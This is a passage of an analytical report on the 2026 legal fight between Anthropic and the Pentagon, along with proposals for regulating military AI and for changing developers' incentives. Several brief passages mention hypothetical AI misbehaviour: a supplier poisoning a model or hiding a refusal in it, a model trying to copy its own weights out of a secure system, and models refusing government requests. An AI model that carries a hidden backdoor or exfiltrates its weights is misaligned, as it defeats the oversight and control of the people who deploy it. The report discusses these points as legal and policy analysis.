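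The blacklisting threatened much more revenue than the loss of the contract did. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's ceiling and about a seventh of the company's annual revenue rate in February.

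Most of the government's bargaining power therefore came from its influence over other companies. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defence work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

A court suspended the measures on 26 March, before anyone could test Anthropic's own estimates of lost revenue. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but the judge gave this little weight because of the suspension. However, one of the two designations stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can survive a ban limited to Pentagon work.

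Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence than most of its safety record that a company will accept losses for its principles, because Hegseth had described the penalty two days earlier. But Anthropic may have expected the refusal to attract customers and staff, so the decision wasn't necessarily a pure sacrifice.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. Challenges under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

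| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin in California | 25 September 2026, by the D.C. Circuit, 2–1 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
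| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hidden malicious code. She reasoned that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, isn't an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but nothing in the record showed that he had done so. Department rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead.

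Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it off or read what users type. It can only offer a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. Lin answered that any software supplier could try to do that, and that only its public criticism set Anthropic apart.

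Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The outcome depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

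The majority relied on two incidents as evidence of the risk. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the company's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

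Lin had found both incidents much less serious. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then confirmed to the department that the company had no objection.

The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But the constitutional guarantees of free speech and fair procedure are the same under both statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the same events violated them.

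The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, and that a customer may exclude a supplier for that reason. Lin asked why the department then went far beyond ending the contract. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is hard to reconcile with a purely contractual motive, although there would have been no dispute if Anthropic had accepted the term.

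The courts also differed over how far to trust the department. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model and found none. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply an altered version later, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. Neither court faulted the technical account of how the models work, so the remaining factual question is whether the Pentagon's own tests would detect a hidden refusal before a model entered service.

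The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could affect far more companies than Anthropic, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Henderson warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA's members have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

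### The ban that remains and the request for a rehearing

Anthropic defeated the broadest measures but lost on the narrower one. Lin's judgment permanently blocked the designation under section 3252 and set aside final decisions by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but it left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. A contractor writing software for the army could not use Claude for that work, but the army's boot supplier could still use it for payroll. The decision doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

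The scope of the ban is still unclear. Steptoe says that to apply it broadly, the department must post a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, and by mid-October it had not done so. The department had also suggested that the ban covers some systems even when contractors aren't using them for department work, which may exceed its powers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The company argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's safeguards, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on fair procedure, and that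 the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. Foretek (2026) reported that the Trump administration opposed the request for a full-court rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That claim is surprising because contractors' lawyers expect the ruling to affect many other suppliers, but such rehearings are rare and the government has good reason to defend a win.

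The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. If the full court agrees with Anthropic only about procedure, Hegseth could give proper notice and impose the same ban again.

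### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's three main US competitors agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms that allow all lawful uses. Hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work. It published some of the wording, which permits all lawful purposes and bars the department from using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

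The second half of that sentence limits the first. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require manual control, so OpenAI's clause may allow a weapon that Anthropic's would have ruled out. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, which would prevent the department from loosening the limit by rewriting its directive.

OpenAI's limit on surveillance became stricter after public criticism. In early March the company announced added wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This appears to cover the phone records example, at least if the agency sets out to track people. But an agency that learned a great deal about Americans while searching the same records for a foreign suspect could argue that the surveillance was unintentional.

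OpenAI also says that it runs its models on its own cloud service, controls their safety measures and keeps security-cleared staff involved. These arrangements could help it detect misuse more easily than Anthropic could. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a company that controls how its model refuses requests has the power to "manipulate" it. OpenAI could therefore face the same designation if it used that control, its most practical protection, against the department's wishes.

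Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published. When he wrote it, OpenAI had just taken his customer and had not yet added the wording on surveillance. OpenAI says that the two companies share much the same concerns and that it addressed them without a confrontation.

According to press reports in April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the AI is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. These are almost the same two uses that Anthropic refused. But the contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so Google has little it can enforce if the Pentagon considers a use lawful.

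xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline, and has not published any separate limits. The full contracts of all three companies remain secret, so an outsider can compare only what the companies or the press have disclosed.

All three agreements depend heavily on what is lawful, which the department judges first. If it judges wrongly, the supplier can complain, sue or leave, but only if it learns what happened. Anthropic's limits had the same weakness, because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its limits differed in that a use could breach the contract even if everyone agreed it was legal.

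### Whether governments or vendors should decide

Hegseth's case rests on democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules, the armed forces might have one surveillance policy in Anthropic's software and another in Google's. A company could also use its limits to obstruct a policy voters had chosen.

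Company limits also raise a practical problem, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, emphasises the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

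This is the government's best argument, but it supports a narrower remedy than blacklisting. The department could have insisted on exceptions agreed in advance, or bought another model for missile defence. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A supplier that declines to sell a product for one purpose doesn't command the military, just as a company that refuses to make landmines doesn't control the army's strategy. The landmine comparison weakens only if the armed forces come to depend on a product that nobody else can supply.

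Supporters of contractual limits answer that elected lawmakers haven't decided the matter. No US statute prohibits autonomous weapons, and much of the law on surveillance dates from before a machine could read everything an agency collects. When the law doesn't address a use, "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to the executive branch, which wants to use the AI. Michael objected in his memo that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", which is what Anthropic intended them to do.

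The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the local radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department very little. But much depends on how these terms are defined. If "mass surveillance" means only illegal surveillance, the department can promise never to conduct it and still analyse every record it may legally buy. A weapon that chooses its own targets after a commander switches it on arguably operates with human involvement.

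The Pentagon might reasonably refuse even a harmless limit, because accepting one would encourage every supplier to ask for more limits. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits since it began using Claude Gov.

Contractual limits can be justified even if companies are no wiser than governments, as long as a temporary limit is better than none until lawmakers act. Bills prompted by the dispute would put similar limits into law. Still, contracts are a poor substitute for legislation, because a company under commercial pressure can abandon its limits, as OpenAI and Google did with their earlier rules.

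### What one company's refusal could achieve

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from doing what Anthropic had refused to help with. The two courts decided only what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, not whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The military gap in this case is a missing rule rather than an exemption, because the United States has no general AI law from which to exempt the Pentagon. If Congress passed such a law with a military exemption, Anthropic's position would be much the same.

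Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two sentences in a contract, which shows that a for-profit company can put a limit on military use ahead of revenue. But competition reduced the effect. The Pentagon had replacements for Claude on its classified networks within months, and their suppliers had little commercial reason to insist on stricter terms than the Pentagon would accept.

Some of those suppliers' staff disagreed with that choice, and employees of OpenAI and Google personally filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. If several frontier developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to negotiate or accept weaker models. However, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break competition law, and after the September ruling each developer would also risk the same penalty as Anthropic. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit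 Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the court that US companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the decision stands.

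## Proposals to bring military AI under rules

A company's limits on military use last only as long as its customer accepts them, so most reformers want rules that bind the armed forces directly. They have proposed narrowing the military exemptions in AI laws, writing a separate law for military AI, agreeing on international rules, and inspecting whether states follow those rules.

### Narrowing the exemption

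The EU's AI Act exempts any system with an exclusively military or national-security purpose from all its requirements. ECNL and Stop Killer Robots want governments to justify exemptions case by case instead. A government would have to show that an exemption is necessary for security and proportionate to the harm that could result. It would also have to assess a system's risks before and during use.

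Suppose an intelligence agency wants to run facial recognition at a railway station after a bomb threat. It could reasonably argue that listing the system in a public register would warn the suspects. But it would struggle to justify skipping tests of whether the software misidentifies people with dark skin, since false matches would waste its officers' time and harm innocent travellers. The agency could stay off the register but would still have to do the tests.

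European courts already use a similar test for surveillance. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states interfere with people's privacy to protect national security only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society". In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's former bulk interception system violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised the interception. By then, Britain had changed its law so that senior judges with access to secret evidence must approve the warrants. Outsiders can therefore check security agencies without publishing their secrets, though approving a warrant is simpler than testing an AI model.

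Governments will object that national security lies outside the EU's authority, but a national parliament could still adopt the test for its own forces. Within the EU, the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings on phone records suggest a compromise, applying the test to private companies that work for security agencies but not to the agencies' own staff.

Narrowing the AI Act's military exemption would have a limited effect on weapons, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems and targeting isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The drafters left it out because they never expected the Act to cover it. If the EU deleted the exemption, software that recognises people's faces for an army would be high-risk, but software that picks out command posts probably would not. Lawmakers would also have to add targeting to the list or require assessments for military AI in general, and they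 did neither when they revised the Act in July 2026.

### A law for the US armed forces

The United States has no general AI law with a military exemption that Congress could narrow, so senators are trying to regulate military AI directly through the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

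The draft covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that they must understand the situation in which a weapon operates, be able to supervise and stop the weapon, and ensure that it complies with US and international law. The Arms Control Association adds that a system must have a fail-safe that switches it to manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

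Logs from a military AI system would help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike. If a log preserves the image, the recommendation and the version of the model, engineers can run the case again. But a neural network's logic is hard to record, so they can't reliably tell from the log why the model classified a truck as a rocket launcher.

The Pentagon would have to sort AI systems into two risk tiers, each with a required level of human judgment. The senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 already requires would become law, and the Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure systems work in realistic conditions. Operators would learn to question and override an AI's output. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as aviation authorities do for near-collisions.

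The draft also bans three uses of AI: deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, applying lethal force with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and some kinds of domestic surveillance.

Much of this repeats existing policy, but an act of Congress would be harder to set aside. Neither a defence secretary nor Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could override it unless the act allowed them to.

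Armed forces tend to resist fixed rules because they fear losing speed and because the technology keeps changing. The committee's draft accommodates them by staying general and by telling the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. That generality is also its weakness. Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills behind the draft fully defines the human control it demands or says how much time an operator needs. The bills also do not systematically require the department to assess likely civilian harm before deploying a system, or to review strikes in which AI contributed to such harm.

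The bills also give little detail on what counts as passing a test. In early trials, the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A rule that only requires testing would have produced these figures but no standard for judging whether the system was good enough to use.

### Where rival bills go further

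Several members of Congress introduced bills in 2026, and the committee borrowed from most of them. Its text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The table lists notable provisions of the other bills, which would add to the committee's text or make it more specific.

| Sponsor | Notable provision | Weakness or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Schiff | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements; testers must include a realistic civilian presence | A "class" could cover many strikes |
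| Kirsten Gillibrand | Bans AI in nuclear targeting as well as launch; covers companies that supply frontier models | The department may delay telling Congress about some sensitive systems |
| Elissa Slotkin | Sets a maximum error rate, equal to that of trained human operators | The limit applies only when the secretary waives the ban on autonomous killing |
| Mark Kelly | Protects the Pentagon's office for reducing civilian harm | Nothing in that part deals specifically with AI |
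| Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs (House) | Commanders must check AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI | Lasts five years and exempts missile defence |

Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), expressly covers semi-autonomous weapons, which current policy exempts from senior review. Gillibrand's bill covers suppliers as well as the military. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the incidents it covers include theft of a model's weights and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a secure system. Covering these incidents would connect military procurement to the loss-of-control risks that frontier developers study.

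Slotkin's error limit is the only numerical standard in the Senate bills. Maven's early accuracy of 60% means an error rate of 40%, compared with 16% for the analysts, so an autonomous weapon with those results would not have qualified for a waiver. The committee's draft drops the waiver, which makes the ban stricter as written but also removes the error limit. Its effect would therefore depend on what the department considers "appropriate" judgment.

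Kelly's bill, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, requires supervision and a means of stopping a weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". These qualifications could weaken the bill's main duties, because an engineer could design a weapon that nobody can recall after launch and then argue that recalling it was never practicable. That argument is reasonable for a missile but not for a drone that circles for hours.

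Bloomberg Law reports that the committee's draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a broad ban may leave unclear which kinds of analysis it covers. Even so, a law would bind the department whichever supplier it used, so the department could not avoid the restrictions by choosing a supplier with a more permissive contract.

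Advocacy groups mostly want Congress to keep and strengthen the Senate's provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the incident repository, the reviews of AI models and the assessments of their effect on privacy, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked for "robust guardrails" in the final bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

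### The unfinished defence bill

Congress had not published a final bill by early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate has not taken up the bill since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The AI rules were not the stated reason. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

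Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. Lawmakers were still pressing for additions to it at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate's plans also include a new command for autonomous warfare, but support for it looked uncertain after 3 December, Defense Daily reported in *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

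The House version takes a lighter approach. It sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and it orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover testing, human intervention and accountability, leaving the details to the department. But it describes the systems it covers more clearly than the current directive does. They include AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

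If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the committee's AI rules could return next year. That gives the rules' supporters less reason to accept a weak compromise now, though waiting for a later bill would leave the Pentagon able to waive its own policies for another year.

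### The talks in Geneva

A national law covers only one country's forces, and governments worry that their rivals won't pass similar laws. Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its members can add rules through protocols, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

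The treaty's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended on the 21st. Governments gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal force, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

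Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter that summarises reports by news organisations including Reuters, the Guardian and Newsweek, describes the two proposals behind the final mandate. The Swiss chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The compromise kept the chair's timetable but dropped the word "negotiate", which would have implied that states were working towards a treaty.

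Russia also opposed swift binding rules, and its procedural objections forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. This difference matters for the next two years because a government that wants a weak text may accept a moderate one, but the consensus rule lets a government that wants no text block any agreement by continuing to object.

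The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts all others. It pointed out that in October, 163 states had supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations. The First Committee handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly and includes every member state. Such a resolution is not legally binding, even after the full Assembly adopts it.

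Many countries support a treaty, but the figure of 163 overstates that support. Banner and Backbone cites a Reuters count of nearly 100 countries that pushed for swift, binding rules, and an NPR count of at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable. NPR placed France and Germany among the countries demanding a timetable, but the Guardian listed them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

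Campaigners propose avoiding the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty outside the convention. When the same convention failed to ban landmines, willing states negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that such bans still make a weapon harder to defend in public and harder to sell. Sceptics can point to Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which gave up landmines when the weapons seemed unnecessary but have left the treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia. Hinton now says that this kind of threat makes autonomous weapons hard to refuse.

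A treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would also leave out much military AI. It would cover weapons that choose their own targets, but not surveillance, military recruitment or software that advises a person. The convention applies to armed conflict, so it would not cover police use either.

### Arms control with inspections

Even governments that want limits on military AI hesitate to accept them if a rival could cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire, and a software update can remove that requirement. Proposals for verification therefore involve inspecting something else.

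In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips that train AI models to check whether developers follow the rules. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model being trained, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. Governments would track chip sales to prevent anyone from building a secret data centre. This might work for frontier models, which need thousands of specialised chips, but it would miss most weapons, because a model that recognises tanks can be small enough to train on a modest number of ordinary computers.

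The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armed forces keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and did during each attack. For each record, the armed forces would give an international body a cryptographic code calculated from the file. The code would not reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After a suspicious strike, inspectors could ask to see that one record and check that it was the original.

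This would protect secrets better than open files would, and it suits a treaty that would try to preserve human decisions. But a matching code proves only that nobody altered the record afterwards, not that the record was genuine to begin with or that the officer on the screen was paying attention. An army could also fail to record an attack, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as satellite images or debris, to know which records to request.

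Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for a military exemption. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, under agreements based on a model called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14 of the model lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives. The usual example is fuel for a submarine's reactor.

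The state must first notify the agency of the planned military use. It must make clear that this use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons while inspections are suspended. The two sides then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will be suspended. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency neither approves the military activity nor learns classified details about it.

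The EU's AI Act has no equivalent procedure. A ministry can use an exempt system without telling any AI regulator, and nobody has to report when the system moves to the police. An AI rule modelled on paragraph 14 would require the ministry to tell an inspectorate that it was taking a system out of civilian oversight, promise not to put it to any banned use, and report its transfer to a civilian agency. The inspectorate wouldn't need to know details such as which vehicles the software can recognise. Regulators could then examine the system before the police started using it, which would partly address the concern that such checks come too late.

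The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a given kilogram can be in only one place, but an army can return a model to civilian oversight and keep a copy. Paragraph 14 is also largely untested, since no state had used it by 2021, when Australia announced plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States, Russia and China, to accept these safeguards. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out the armed forces that other governments worry about most.

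### Which proposals would reach the officer with ten seconds

Current rules are hard to apply to a program that recommends a building for attack and gives an officer ten seconds to respond, because a person makes the final decision. Several of the proposals would also fail to cover such a program.

| Proposal | Would it cover the program? | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower exemption in the AI Act | Only if lawmakers also added targeting or a general duty to assess military AI | The army would assess risks before and during use |
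| Senate committee's draft | Probably, as AI used in targeting | Testing, training, records and a required level of human judgment |
| House defence bill | Yes, because it names AI that recommends the use of force | The Pentagon would have to write rules for such programs |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | Yes, if the program generates the target | Commanders would check the target against a non-AI source |
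| Geneva instrument | Probably not, because an officer approves each strike | Nothing |
| Arms control with inspections | Only if the agreement covered decision-support systems | Sealed records of what the officer saw and did |

In 2024 Senator Peter Welch proposed a law on AI-enabled weapons, "targeting, and related decision support systems", according to his office's *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024). It would have required a register of such systems and yearly risk assessments. AGORA's *AWARE Act of 2024* (2024) records that the bill is now defunct.

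The Senate committee's draft would probably improve the program and its user's training, but might not slow down the program or the user. Just Security observes that the bills focus more on the decision to use force than on the work that leads up to it. Before that decision, AI may have helped to analyse a neighbourhood's daily routines, nominate a building as a target and rank it above others. By the time an officer sees the recommendation, an error in those earlier steps may look like an established fact.

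In the war with Iran, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer later stated under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one target about every three minutes. Because many teams can work at once, this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, and none of the Senate bills would require the armed forces to record that time.

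The requirement for a non-AI source, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would change the officer's job most. Somebody would have to find a second source for each of those 2,000 targets, such as a surveillance report or a person watching the building. If the check took longer than ten seconds, the army would have to hire more analysts or strike fewer targets. Commanders would probably object to either change, and the exemption for missile defence covers only cases in which waiting is plainly impossible.

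A second source helps only if it is accurate and current. During the same opening period of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI error, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. A rule that required only a non-AI source's agreement could have allowed the strike. A useful version would also have to specify how recent the source must be and require commanders to record any warning they override.

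## Proposals to change what companies gain from safety

New rules for armed forces would not change AI developers' commercial reasons to hurry. To change those reasons, some reformers have proposed fines, liability and insurance that make unsafe conduct expensive, and laws that let outsiders see what companies do. Others want to move decisions away from investors, or to let a careful company slow down without falling behind its rivals.

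### Fines in the EU

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models for breaking the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $70 billion could pay up to $2.1 billion.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations could do so. The supplier must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a supplier for neglecting these duties even if no accident has happened. Suppose the duties included the $1 billion precaution from the earlier example. If skipping it carried a 50% chance of the maximum fine, a company with a $70 billion turnover would face an expected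 fine of $1.05 billion, so it would expect to save money by taking the precaution.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. EU data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of its turnover. A 1% fine on the company in the example would be $0.7 billion, less than the cost of the precaution.

The Commission's stronger threat is to restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, two months off that market would cost it about $2.3 billion. But the Act leaves suppliers a lot of choice over how they reduce risk. A company that skipped an expensive precaution could argue that a cheaper one worked just as well, and the Commission would need enough technical staff to prove otherwise.

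### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company compensate its victims, whereas fines go to governments. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 makes it easier to sue over defective software, including AI. The software's maker owes compensation for injuries even if it wasn't negligent, and judges may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. The directive doesn't require companies to hold enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

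Compulsory insurance would give the developer a financial reason to take the $1 billion precaution. The developer had $20 billion, so cutting the risk from 3% to 1% would have saved it only 2% of that, or $0.4 billion, in expected damages, and it declined. If the law required it to be able to pay $60 billion, the same cut in risk would save it $1.2 billion, more than the precaution costs.

This result assumes that a court would almost certainly make the developer pay. If the chance fell below about 83%, the saving would be less than $1 billion. A negligence rule would raise the saving to $1.8 billion, because a careful developer would owe nothing. But a judge would have to recognise that leaving out the precaution was careless, which could be hard because good practice in AI changes every few months.

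The result also assumes that insurers can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Suppose the developer keeps its own $20 billion at risk and insures the other $40 billion. A premium equal to the expected claims would be $1.2 billion without the precaution and $0.4 billion with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $0.8 billion in premiums and $0.4 billion in its own expected losses, or $1.2 billion in total. If the insurer can't tell, it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will skip the precaution as before.

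Critics doubt that anyone would sell that much coverage. US law requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and to pay into a shared fund after an accident, but together these provide only about $16 billion. Supporters can reply that pooling worked for a risk no single insurer would accept, and that it gives each operator a reason to watch the others. But Congress also capped the industry's liability at roughly the size of the pool. A developer whose liability was capped at $16 billion would save only $0.32 billion by taking the precaution, even less than the uninsured developer would.

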